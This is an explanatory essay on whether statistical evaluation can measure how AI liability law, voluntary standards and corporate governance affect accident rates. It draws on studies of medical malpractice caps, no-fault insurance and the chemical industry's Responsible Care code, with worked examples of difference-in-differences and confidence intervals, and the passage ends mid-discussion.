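# Whether Statistical Evaluation Can Measure What AI Governance Does to Accident Rates

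## What is the question, and what would an answer look like?

AI governance covers the laws, standards, voluntary commitments and company rules meant to make artificial intelligence safer and to settle who is responsible for the harm it does. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much any AI governance measure reduces accidents. In older industries, economists and epidemiologists produce such figures by statistical evaluation. They compare accident rates where a measure applies with rates where it does not, and try to work out how much of the difference the measure caused. It is an open question whether the same methods would work for AI governance, and whether the results would be worth the effort.

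Nathan Barnard and Erin Robertson raised the question in *AI governance and strategy*, a list of research projects they wanted someone to take on, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. They disclosed that neither had ever held a job in AI governance research. They believed that government regulation had reduced accident rates in air travel, nuclear power, finance and pharmaceuticals, and that something similar might work for AI. Researchers had written many case studies of single regulatory regimes, but Barnard knew of no statistical work on the average effect of, say, US federal regulation or of founding a new regulatory agency. One paper had gathered case studies of non-binding standards in other industries but had not tried to estimate their effect on accident rates. Barnard and Robertson had also found no good empirical work on liability in industries plausibly similar to AI,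 such as oil, where accidents are rare but large. They were unsure whether industry self-regulatory bodies lower accident rates at all.

They acknowledged that the work would be hard, because good data are difficult to get and a shortage of natural experiments makes credible causal estimates difficult. But they argued that the alternative is worse, because without such work people should be "extremely uncertain" about standards that lack the force of law.

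A commenter who liked the list doubted this part of it. Robust statistical work is slower and harder than the usual mixture of case studies, best guesses and expert estimates, and the commenter was not sure it would be worth the extra effort. The reply was that good statistical work on interventions often finds effect sizes that vary widely enough to justify the effort. On this view, case studies and expert consensus are valuable but leave large uncertainties about how liability law, soft law and corporate governance affect accident rates, so the next piece of research should more often be statistical. One concession in the reply was that statistics are needed even more in forecasting and in estimating the risk of misuse, where opinion rests mostly on theory, whereas opinion about governance measures already has some empirical basis.

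Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to. If effects do vary widely (the reply gave no figures), there is something worth learning, but that doesn't mean a study could reveal it. Barnard and Robertson had already conceded most of a sceptic's case on that point. The commenter was asking about cost, which depends on the measure being studied and the data used.

### Three kinds of measure

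Liability law determines when those who cause harm must pay the people they harmed. The most important current example for AI is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive adapts the 1985 product rules to digital goods. It treats software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that liability under the directive is strict, so people who sue must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a recent correction to the text settled that date.

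Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability compensates people after a harm and also gives companies a reason to prevent the next one, since they might have to pay for it. Only prevention can show up in an accident rate. A liability law could compensate victims very well without improving safety, and an evaluation of accident rates would then correctly find no effect, even though many people would want to keep the law.

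Soft law means standards, codes and commitments that set expectations but that courts will not enforce. In September 2026 several large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and deployment, internal teams to verify the monitoring, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

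Corporate governance is the ownership, boards, incentives and internal controls used to direct a company. Barnard and Robertson suggest it might matter for safety because senior managers know only part of what happens in their own firm, so they need channels and oversight to learn of risks in time. The accord's board committee is a current example of such oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable the White House announced after a meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and will aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

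So the same document is soft law in its form and corporate governance in much of its content. A study of "the accord" would estimate the combined effect of a public promise, an auditor, an internal team and a committee, so a company could not use it to decide which of the four to keep.

### The quantities

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened, such as miles driven, years a plant has operated, or hours of use. Accident counts alone can mislead because exposure changes too. If a product has twice as many accidents as last year but people use it four times as much, its accident rate has halved.

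The effect size of a measure is how much it changes the accident rate compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the measure. A convenient way to express the effect is the rate ratio, the accident rate with the measure divided by the rate without it. A rate ratio of 0.8 means a 20% reduction in the accident rate, 1 means no change, and 1.1 means a 10% increase.

A company either had the board committee last year or did not, so nobody can observe its accident rate that year both with and without one. Every estimate of an effect therefore includes a guess about the rate that wasn't observed, and the usual methods differ mainly in what that guess is based on.

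In a case study, a researcher reconstructs one accident, company or regulatory regime in detail and argues from the sequence of events what would have happened otherwise. Barnard and Robertson want this kind of evidence when they ask for cases in which an ethics board plausibly prevented a harm. An expert estimate takes the counterfactual from the judgment of people who know the field, who are asked how much a rule would reduce accidents and answer with a number or a range. Statistical evaluation takes the counterfactual from data, usually the accident rates of similar companies or places that the measure did not reach. It is the only one of the three methods whose estimate other people can recompute, and they can also find out if the estimate was poor.

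### A worked example

Suppose a safety rule takes effect at some industrial sites and not at others. The hypothetical figures below give accidents per 1,000 site-years (one site-year is one site operating for one year).

| | Before | After | Change | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites under the rule | 20 | 15 | −5 | 0.75 |
| Sites elsewhere | 20 | 18 | −2 | 0.90 |

In the first row, accidents fell by 25% after the rule. Treating this before-and-after figure as the rule's effect uses last year's rate as the counterfactual, and so assumes that nothing else changed. But accidents also fell at sites with no rule, perhaps because equipment got better everywhere.

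Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated group. Here that is −5 minus −2, or −3, so the rule prevented 3 accidents per 1,000 site-years. Dividing the treated group's ratio by the untreated group's gives 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83, a reduction of about 17%, and the rest of the 25% reduction would have happened anyway.

The before-and-after figure for AI would be especially hard to trust. The EU directive begins to apply on 9 December 2026, and the accord's signatories promise to have their auditors by the end of that month. If accidents with the signatories' products became rarer in 2027, a simple comparison with 2026 would not show whether the fall was due to the directive, the auditors, or new models the companies had released in the meantime.

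The 17% figure holds only if, without the rule, the accident rate at the sites under it would have changed in the same way as the rate elsewhere did. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. It allows the two groups to start at different levels. No data can prove the assumption, because it concerns a situation that never occurred. Researchers can check whether the groups' rates moved together over several earlier years, but this provides only some reassurance.

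The assumption can fail because legislators often act after a bad year. Suppose the sites under the rule normally had 18 accidents per 1,000 site-years, and the 20 was bad luck. Their rate would have returned to 18 without the rule, and the general improvement of 10% would have lowered it to 16.2. The fair comparison is then 15 against 16.2, a reduction of about 7%, and more than half of the apparent effect was a return to the normal rate. The comparison can also understate the effect. If sites elsewhere hear of the rule and copy it, their rate falls because of the rule too, and subtracting that fall hides part of the effect.

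The researcher also has to choose a scale, though the choice matters less here than it usually would because both groups start at 20. If the sites elsewhere had instead fallen from 40 to 36, that would still be a 10% fall, and the ratio method would again give 0.83. But their rate would have fallen by 4, so under the subtraction method the estimated effect of the rule would be only 1 fewer accident per 1,000 site-years, a reduction of about 6% from an expected 16. The researcher should say whether "in the same way" means by the same amount or by the same proportion, preferably before seeing the results.

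### Who chose the measure?

Companies that choose to adopt a safety measure differ from those that do not in ways that affect accidents, a problem called self-selection. A company may sign a voluntary code because it was already careful, which makes the code look more effective than it is. Or it may sign because it has just had a scandal, which may make the code look less effective. Difference-in-differences removes any gap between the groups that stays constant over time, but it does not help if the companies that sign were about to improve anyway.

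The best cure is for something other than the company's own choice to decide whether a measure applies to it. In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control assign a measure to some companies and not to others, much as chance would. The EU directive offers a rough approximation, because countries have been late by different amounts in writing it into national law, and AI companies did not choose those differences. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its new act on 27 October 2026, while The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) placed Spain at an early stage that same month. But a company that sells one model throughout Europe has little reason to make it safer in Germany than in Spain, so the accident rates might not differ even if the law works.

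When companies choose whether to adopt a measure, an instrumental variable can sometimes make the comparison valid. An instrumental variable influences who receives the measure but affects accidents in no other way. For example, a voluntary safety programme might have a single office, with half of nearby sites enrolling but only a fifth of distant ones. If distance has nothing else to do with accidents, any difference in accident rates between the two groups must come from the extra enrolment. With 17.1 accidents per 1,000 site-years at nearby sites and 18 at distant ones, the 30-percentage-point difference in enrolment accounts for the gap of 0.9. Enrolment therefore prevents 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 accidents per 1,000 site-years at the sites whose decision depended on distance. But if inspectors also visit nearby sites more often, the estimate is wrong, and the error may not show in the accident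 data alone.

### How sure is the number?

Accidents are partly random, so a site can have a good year by chance, even in a perfect comparison. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate, calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in a set share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The interval covers only chance, so it does not widen when the parallel trends assumption fails.

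The table gives rates but not the number of accidents behind them, and the precision of the estimate depends heavily on that number. Suppose each cell covers exactly 1,000 site-years, so that the counts are 20, 15, 20 and 18. If accidents occur independently, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly the square root of 1/20 + 1/15 + 1/20 + 1/18, or 0.47. Dividing and multiplying the estimate of 0.83 by about 2.5 gives a 95% interval from 0.33 to 2.1, so the rule may have prevented two thirds of accidents or doubled them. With a hundred times as much exposure and the same rates, the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.91, which a legislator could use. A usable answer to Barnard and Robertson's question would, like this second result, give a rate ratio for a particular measure with an interval narrow enough to affect a decision, along with a stated reason to believe the comparison.

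Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention, a study detects an effect when its 95% interval excludes a ratio of 1, and the result is then called statistically significant. For a true reduction of 17%, the larger study has a power of about 97%, and the smaller one has a power of less than 10%. Because the worst AI accidents are rare, studies of them are more likely to have small counts.

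So "no significant effect" does not mean "no effect". The smaller study would almost certainly find no significant effect even if the rule prevented one accident in six. Its interval includes both 1 and 0.83, so it provides no evidence against the rule and very little evidence of anything else. By contrast, an estimate of 0.99 with an interval from 0.96 to 1.02 would be evidence of no effect. It would also be reported as "no significant effect", but it rules out a reduction much above 4%, so a government could reasonably drop the rule because of it.

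Small studies can also overstate a rule's effect. If the other three counts stayed the same, accidents at the sites under the rule would have to fall from 20 to 5 before the smaller study's interval excluded 1. The estimated reduction would then be 72%, about four times the true one. If journals and advocates ignore the null results and repeat the significant ones, readers will hear only that the rule was a great success.

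## Does liability law reduce accidents, and by how much?

Liability for accidents falls mostly under tort law, a branch of civil law, and economists call its preventive effect deterrence. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes should keep spending on safety as long as an extra dollar of precaution saves it more than a dollar in expected damages. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) applies this reasoning to doctors. In the simplest version of its model, a doctor chooses α, the probability of making a harmful error, and gets a payoff of B(α) − Hα. H is the liability the doctor can expect if an error occurs. B is everything else the doctor gets out of the work, and it rises with α because care takes time and effort. The doctor does best where B′(α) = H, the point at which the benefit of taking slightly less care equals the expected liability it adds. If a new law lowers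 H, the doctor takes less care and makes more errors.

### Why the effect might be small

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent accidents if it expects to pay for only a small share of the harm it causes, which is often the case. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) cites earlier research showing that victims of negligent medical errors file a claim in only 2–3% of cases, and that about half of those who file receive any money. So roughly 1–1.5% of negligent errors lead to a payment. If a company expected to pay for 1.5% of the harm it caused, a $10,000 precaution that prevented $100,000 of harm would save it only $1,500, so it would be better off financially without the precaution.

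Courts could in theory make up for rare claims by awarding higher damages, but criminologists have found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Van Rooij and Brownlee also describe a laboratory game in which students could claim damages from players who harmed them. Damages equal to the harm did not stop cooperation from breaking down over time. Cooperation improved only when the chance of a successful claim was high enough or the damages were three times the normal amount.

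Unclear causation makes claims rarer still. According to Dewees and Trebilcock (1992), in *The Efficacy of the Tort System and Its Alternatives*, deterrence requires that victims can get to court without excessive barriers, that people know and understand the legal standards, and that damages reflect the full social cost of the wrongdoing. Someone whose illness may or may not have come from a nearby factory will have trouble getting to court.

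Insurance weakens the incentive in a different way, because the insurer pays the damages. Economists call the resulting loss of care moral hazard. An insurer can restore some of the incentive by charging careless customers more, but Currie and MacLeod point out that American malpractice insurers set premiums by specialty and area, so a doctor's own record has little effect on the premium. Doctors still dislike being sued, because a lawsuit takes time and causes stress, and any settlement goes into a federal database that hospitals can search. Currie and MacLeod conclude that the law influences doctors mainly through the probability of a lawsuit and much less through the size of the award.

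A company can also be judgment-proof, meaning that it doesn't own enough to pay for the harm it might do. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. Expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose at most $50 million, so its expected loss is only $0.5 million a year. If a precaution cost $1 million a year and halved the risk, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, but the company would turn it down because it would save only $0.25 million.

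Theory doesn't settle whether liability reduces accidents or increases them. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, argue that sellers pass the cost of liability on to their customers, which raises the price of things that make people safer, such as medicines, safety equipment and doctors' services. If people buy less of these as a result, more people get hurt. Potential victims may also take fewer precautions if they expect generous compensation.

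### Malpractice, directors and cars

Van Rooij and Brownlee brought together the existing literature reviews on tort and deterrence. They found no conclusive evidence either way in any domain except the liability of company directors to their shareholders.

Most of the underlying studies examine American tort reform, meaning laws that make it harder to sue or reduce what a successful plaintiff receives. If liability deters harm, harm should rise after these laws take effect. The largest group of studies concerns medical malpractice. In one review of 37 studies, eight examined whether caps on non-economic damages (compensation for pain and suffering) affected the quality of care, and six of those eight found no association.

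The evidence on directors comes from studies of their liability insurance. Directors with more cover have less to fear from a shareholder lawsuit, so they should take more risks. Seven studies found signs of this. Companies whose directors had insurance paid too much for the firms they acquired and were more likely to restate their earnings. Among 72 companies that went public between 1992 and 1996, the shares of those with more cover performed worse over the next three years.

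This evidence for deterrence is weaker than it sounds. Directors choose how much insurance to buy, and those who know their shares are overpriced have good reason to buy a lot. The insurance could then be a sign of existing trouble, in which case removing it would not have made the directors more honest. The outcomes are also financial, and a director who would overpay for an acquisition might still be careful about a safety risk, where the victims are strangers rather than shareholders.

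Researchers estimate liability's effect on car accidents by studying no-fault insurance, which some governments have adopted in place of ordinary liability. Under no-fault, victims get partial compensation directly from insurance, and the driver who caused the accident no longer owes them those damages. Six studies, including Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia's 2004 study of traffic deaths, found 2% to 15% more fatal accidents under no-fault. Another five studies found no effect, including the one that looked at the broadest range of accidents.

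Van Rooij and Brownlee call these findings mixed, but they lean toward more deaths. Six of the eleven studies found a significant increase, and none found fewer deaths. If no-fault made no difference, only about one study in 40 would find a significant increase by chance. Most of the studies cover the same country over overlapping periods, so a shared flaw could push several in the same direction. Researchers may also be more willing to publish an increase than a null result. Even so, a small increase in deaths seems more likely than none.

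Dewees and Trebilcock, whose review is the main source for the other kinds of accident, also thought that tort law deterred best on the roads. They considered the evidence mixed for malpractice and defective products. In workplaces, they found that the levies employers pay for workers' compensation seemed to prevent more accidents than lawsuits had.

### Four studies of the same reform

Van Rooij and Brownlee list Currie and MacLeod's study as one of the two that did find an association between caps and the quality of care. They report that preventable complications of childbirth fell by 6% after states introduced caps, but the original paper found that complications rose by 6%, as the deterrence theory predicts. The abstract of the journal version, *First Do No Harm?* (2008), also reports that caps increase complications. The other study found lower mortality among heart patients aged 45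 to 65 after caps, so with the error corrected, the two studies found opposite effects on the quality of care.

Currie and MacLeod studied American birth records from 1989 to 2001, using a 10% sample of births in states whose tort laws changed during that time, almost 2.4 million births. They compared births before and after each change with births in states where the law stayed the same, adjusting for permanent differences between counties and for each state's trend. A cap on non-economic damages raised the share of births with a preventable complication by 1.59 percentage points, from an average of 26.5%. The standard error was 0.73 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 3.0 points. Caesarean sections rose by about 5%.

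Currie and MacLeod also studied reforms to joint and several liability, a rule that lets a plaintiff collect all the damages from any one defendant, including a hospital that was only slightly to blame. Several states changed the rule so that a defendant owed the full amount only if it bore at least half the responsibility. Preventable complications then fell by 13%. Currie and MacLeod argue that plaintiffs now had to pursue whoever was most responsible, so a careless doctor could no longer rely on a richer defendant to pay. The reform reduced liability for many defendants but increased it for the people who could best prevent the harm.

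Two checks make these results more believable. Neither reform affected complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as breech births. The timing of the changes also fits doctors' incentives. A new reform applies only to later injuries, so doctors have no reason to react before it takes effect. But when a court strikes a reform down, the old rules apply even to injuries that have already happened, so a doctor who expects the ruling should react early. Currie and MacLeod found no change in the year before reforms of joint and several liability took effect, while preventable complications rose by about 2.5 percentage points in the year before courts struck such reforms down.

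Rubin and Shepherd reached nearly the opposite conclusion about caps. They studied non-traffic accidental deaths in every state from 1981 to 2000 and estimated the effects of eight reforms at once. Caps on non-economic damages were associated with 3.5% fewer deaths, and product liability reform, which limits when manufacturers must pay for defective products, with 3.8% fewer. Letting courts reduce awards by what the victim's own insurance paid was associated with 4.7% more deaths, possibly because some injurers then paid nothing. Rubin and Shepherd estimated that the reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths over the whole period.

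That total depends heavily on whether the model gives each state its own trend. When Rubin and Shepherd added state trends, which Currie and MacLeod used throughout, three of the four beneficial reforms lost statistical significance, and the effect of caps became only borderline significant. Product liability reform had contributed the largest share of the 24,000, nearly 17,000 deaths, and its estimated effect fell to almost zero. State trends can hide a real effect that builds up slowly, so the first model isn't necessarily wrong. Rubin and Shepherd also checked whether deaths had started to fall in the two years before a reform and mostly found that they had not. Anyone who quotes the 24,000 should also report the results with state trends.

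Their attempt to correct for states' choice of reforms makes the estimates less credible. They used the Republican share of the state legislature and the number of people working in law as instrumental variables. For a change in the rules on interest owed before judgment, the resulting coefficient of −0.86 implies that accidental deaths fell by 58%. It is hard to believe that interest rules could have such a large effect. More likely, Republican states and states with many lawyers differ in other ways that affect accidents.

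| Study | Reform | Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currie and MacLeod | Cap on non-economic damages | Preventable complications of childbirth | 1.06 | 1.01–1.11 |
| Currie and MacLeod | Limit on joint and several liability | Preventable complications of childbirth | 0.87 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Rubin and Shepherd | Cap on non-economic damages | Accidental deaths outside traffic | 0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |
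| Rubin and Shepherd, with state trends | Cap on non-economic damages | Accidental deaths outside traffic | 0.98 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Rubin and Shepherd | Product liability reform | Accidental deaths outside traffic | 0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Rubin and Shepherd, with state trends | Product liability reform | Accidental deaths outside traffic | 1.00 | 0.98–1.02 |

The ratios and intervals follow from the studies' coefficients and standard errors.

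Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, agree with Currie and MacLeod on caps. They used difference-in-differences to study hospitals in five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005. They measured outcomes with Patient Safety Indicators, which a federal health agency developed to count adverse events in hospitals. After the caps, preventable adverse events rose relative to the comparison states. In the working-paper abstract posted by Public Citizen, they describe the evidence as consistent across the indicators in general.

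*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) found that caps on damages had no significant effect on hospital deaths from selected conditions, avoidable admissions, cancer screening or injuries to mothers during childbirth. The study used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. Its confidence intervals were fairly narrow. The interval for hospital deaths included at most a 2% reduction in mortality from having no cap, which rules out a large effect.

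Frakes and Jena then tested a change in the legal standard for doctors. American courts usually judge a doctor by the customary practice of the profession, so the profession largely sets its own standard, and mostly those who fall below it are held liable. Roughly 16 states moved from local custom to a national standard during the period. Quality improved substantially in places where it had been low and the change raised the standard. It did not fall where the national standard was lower than local practice. In a 2015 draft of the paper, they compare the new standard to a new speed limit and a damage cap to a smaller speeding fine.

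### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when different kinds of tort reform are studied separately. Currie and MacLeod's two reforms moved complications in opposite directions, so a study that combined them could find no effect even if both mattered. When they left the other reforms out of the model, the estimated effect of caps fell from 1.59 points to −0.09. They explain that states often passed caps and limits on joint and several liability together, and the effects cancelled out. That is plausible, but it means the sign of their result for caps depends on which other laws are in the model.

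The studies also measure different outcomes. Falls, poisonings and drownings made up about half of the deaths in Rubin and Shepherd's data, and many of these accidents leave nobody to sue. If liability law affected only a minority of the deaths, a 3.5% fall overall would require a much bigger fall among those. Childbirth complications depend more directly on what a doctor does, but Currie and MacLeod found no change in the share of newborns with low Apgar scores, which rate a baby's condition just after birth. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, describe a similar split in Zabinski and Black's results, with more non-fatal incidents after caps but no detectable change in deaths. However, Frakes and Jena found no effect of caps on non-fatal harm, so the studies don't consistently show that liability prevents minor harm but not deaths.

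The most serious problem is that few states changed their caps. Currie and MacLeod had data on millions of births, but a cap applies to a whole state at once, and only eight states changed theirs during the study. Even a hundred times as many births in those states would hardly have helped. Two states introduced caps, four had them struck down in court, and Illinois and Ohio did both. Illinois and Ohio also changed joint and several liability on the same dates, so they do little to separate the effects of the two reforms. Leaving out a single large state, such as Illinois or Texas, made the estimated effect of caps on complications noticeably less certain. Zabinski and Black had five reforming states. An earlier version of their study had only Texas, so any other change in Texas hospitals at the time could have looked like an effect of the cap.

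The results are also harder to interpret because studies cover different periods and states reform at different times. In an ordinary difference-in-differences study, a state that reformed early can end up in the comparison group for one that reforms later, which distorts the comparison if the effect of the early reform is still growing. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that studies of tort reform have rarely dealt with this problem because most were published before economists understood it.

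Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on non-economic damages reduce malpractice risk for doctors without generally harming patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from lower liability, paid for the work. The conclusion is still reasonable for deaths but harder to accept for non-fatal harm in hospitals, given Zabinski and Black's findings. The review is more favourable to limits on joint and several liability. In obstetrics, six results showed better quality, three showed no effect and none showed harm.

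Most central estimates of how a change in liability law affects harm lie between a 13% reduction and a 15% increase, and many are close to zero. But the changes studied were small. A damages cap limits one part of the award and leaves the rest of the liability system in place, and the average cap in Currie and MacLeod's data was about $474,000. The closest thing to a test of liability as a whole comes from American military bases, where active-duty patients cannot sue their doctors. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found less spending on these patients but no evidence of worse birth outcomes. Military doctors answer to a chain of command, which may provide some of the deterrence that lawsuits provide elsewhere.

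### Few firms and large losses

Pollution and industrial disasters are a better comparison for advanced AI than accidents caused by doctors and drivers, who are numerous and mostly cause accidents with only a few victims. Few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and a serious accident could harm a great many people. The reviews have little on pollution or industrial disasters, however. For environmental damage, van Rooij and Brownlee rely on four studies in Dewees and Trebilcock's 1992 review, which found no conclusive evidence of deterrence. Dewees and Trebilcock thought tort law deterred environmental damage less than any other kind of accident they considered. Environmental regulation had notable successes, though sometimes at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. The 1992 review can't cover later research, but it gives no reason to think the older literature would have answered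 Barnard and Robertson's complaint about industries such as oil.

Liability law has trouble with both gradual and sudden environmental harm. If a small leak makes a few people ill over many years, they may never be able to prove what caused their illness. The company responsible for a plant explosion is easy to identify, but it may go bankrupt before it has paid for more than a fraction of the damage.

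Compulsory insurance is a possible answer to the bankruptcy problem. Suppose the law made the company with $50 million in assets insure the full $1 billion. An insurer that set the premium at the expected loss would charge $10 million a year, or $5 million once the company had halved its risk. The company would then be willing to spend $1 million on the precaution. This works only if the insurer can tell that the company is safer. If the premium is the same either way, the company has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

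Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it, and applies the answer to companies developing advanced AI. Insurers can inspect their customers, insist on safety standards, refuse cover and fund safety research. But they can also cut prices to win business, or settle for a checklist that nobody takes seriously. Trout argues that insurers can do the most good where a catastrophe would hurt people who aren't the company's customers. Customers who get hurt can take their business elsewhere, which gives a company a stronger market incentive to prevent small accidents with its products than to prevent a disaster that harms outsiders. Trout also thinks AI companies underinvest in safety because they are racing for market share, competitors benefit from their safety research, and founders tend to be overconfident.

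Trout does not expect ordinary insurance to fix this. He proposes a law that would require the few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably with a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. Joint owners would share the losses, so each would have a reason to care whether the others were careful. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the article.

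The studies of directors and doctors are not encouraging. Insurers charged companies more when their directors were more likely to be sued, but van Rooij and Brownlee report no clear evidence that the higher premiums made directors more careful. Researchers who interviewed people in the industry found that insurers did not monitor the companies they covered. Currie and MacLeod observed that malpractice insurers do not adjust premiums to a doctor's own record. Trout could fairly answer that an insurer with five customers and a possible loss of billions has much more reason to watch its customers closely than one with thousands of small policies. But such an insurer would have few accidents to learn from, so it would have to set its premiums largely by judgment. Trout argues from economic theory and past cases, and does not estimate how much the requirement would reduce accidents.

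### What carries over to AI developers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive increases liability for software makers, whereas most of the studies above measured what happened when liability fell. An increase may not have the same size of effect as a decrease. Frakes and Jena found that doctors provided better care when the law raised the standard they had to meet, but not worse care when it lowered the standard. If AI companies behaved the same way, studies of tort reform would understate how much the directive could reduce accidents. A company that already has a safety team and tests might well keep them after liability is cut, whereas a company without them would have to introduce them when liability rises.

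Malpractice law lets doctors defend themselves by pointing to customary practice. The directive's strict liability gives companies no such defence, which removes one of the reasons Frakes and Jena give for the weak effect of caps. But courts have little experience of deciding when an AI model is defective. Until they have more, a developer may know that it is liable for defects without knowing what to change, whereas the national standards that improved medical care gave doctors fairly clear instructions.

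Proving causation should be manageable when a robot injures a worker, but much harder when an AI system gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice. Even in malpractice, where the patient knows which doctor to blame, few victims file claims. If victims of AI accidents file as rarely, an ordinary accident will have a small expected cost for the company responsible, however strict the law is.

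The results on joint and several liability may be the most useful for AI, because several companies are often involved in the same accident. One may train the model, another build a product on it, and a third deploy that product. If victims sue the richest of the three, the other two have little reason to be careful. Currie and MacLeod's results suggest that who pays can matter more than how much. But their evidence comes from childbirth in a handful of states, and a hospital can monitor its doctors much more closely than a model developer can monitor its customers.

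Doctors may also be a poor guide to how strongly companies respond to liability, because insurance covers nearly all of the financial cost of claims against doctors. A large AI company that pays its own damages has more to lose from an ordinary claim. For a catastrophe, however, evidence from doctors may overstate the company's response, because the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

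Rubin and Shepherd's argument about prices applies to AI too. If an AI system drives more safely than people do, or catches tumours that doctors miss, then liability that raises its price or delays its release will lead to some accidents that the system would have prevented. They also point out that manufacturers often set one price for the whole country, so a law in one state can change prices everywhere, and a comparison between states will miss that part of the effect. An evaluation of AI liability would also miss part of the effect if it counted only accidents involving AI products. It would also have to count road deaths in ordinary cars and tumours missed by doctors working without AI.

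## Do voluntary standards and industry self-regulation reduce accidents?

A company that breaks a voluntary standard does not owe anyone damages, so soft law must influence companies in some other way, possibly through a shared reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public lost trust in the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company could do little about this alone. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care and required all its members to follow it.

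Responsible Care contains over 100 management practices, covering areas such as process safety, pollution and emergency response. They specify what a company should do but not what results it should achieve. In the 1990s each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

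King and Lenox explain why a code without penalties might still work. Chief executives can embarrass each other at meetings, managers can come to value safety for its own sake, and companies can learn from each other. But such a code can also hide carelessness. If every member looks responsible from the outside, a careless company can join and enjoy the better reputation without changing anything.

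Economists have evaluated Responsible Care several times, with different outcomes and methods, and have reached different conclusions.

### Who joined?

King and Lenox found that the chemical companies in the programme in 1990 were larger and better known than the rest, and polluted more than others of similar size in the same line of business. Li, Khanna and Vidovic point out in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014) that self-selection could distort an evaluation in either direction.

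*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) covers 2,963 American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers must report to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Plants owned by Responsible Care members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plant-years, against 1.12 at other plants. The rate ratio is 1.42, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.13 to 1.78 calculated from the accident counts. It is more likely that large plants with hazardous processes have more accidents, and also tend to belong to companies that joined, than that Responsible Care caused about 40% more accidents.

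### Emissions

King and Lenox studied emissions instead of accidents because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. They then tested whether members improved on this measure faster than other companies.

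Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year (95% interval 0.018 to 0.072). A typical company's score moved by about 0.4 points in a year. King and Lenox then added fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between companies by comparing each one with itself over time. The estimated gap grew to 0.070 points a year, but the interval now ran from 0.148 points slower to 0.008 points faster. Fixed effects make the comparison fairer but much less precise, because the estimate depends only on the few companies that joined or left the programme during the study.

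The industry as a whole also improved faster after 1990, and nearly all of the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to companies that had not joined. The code also calls for members to train their suppliers and customers. If non-members improved because of the programme, the comparison understates its benefit.

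In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for self-selection with instrumental variables. One of their instruments relies on companies joining Responsible Care as a whole, while each plant pollutes separately. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, and if Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. If plants like the Louisiana one become cleaner, the programme is probably responsible. This works only if Dow doesn't apply what it learned in New Jersey to its other plants.

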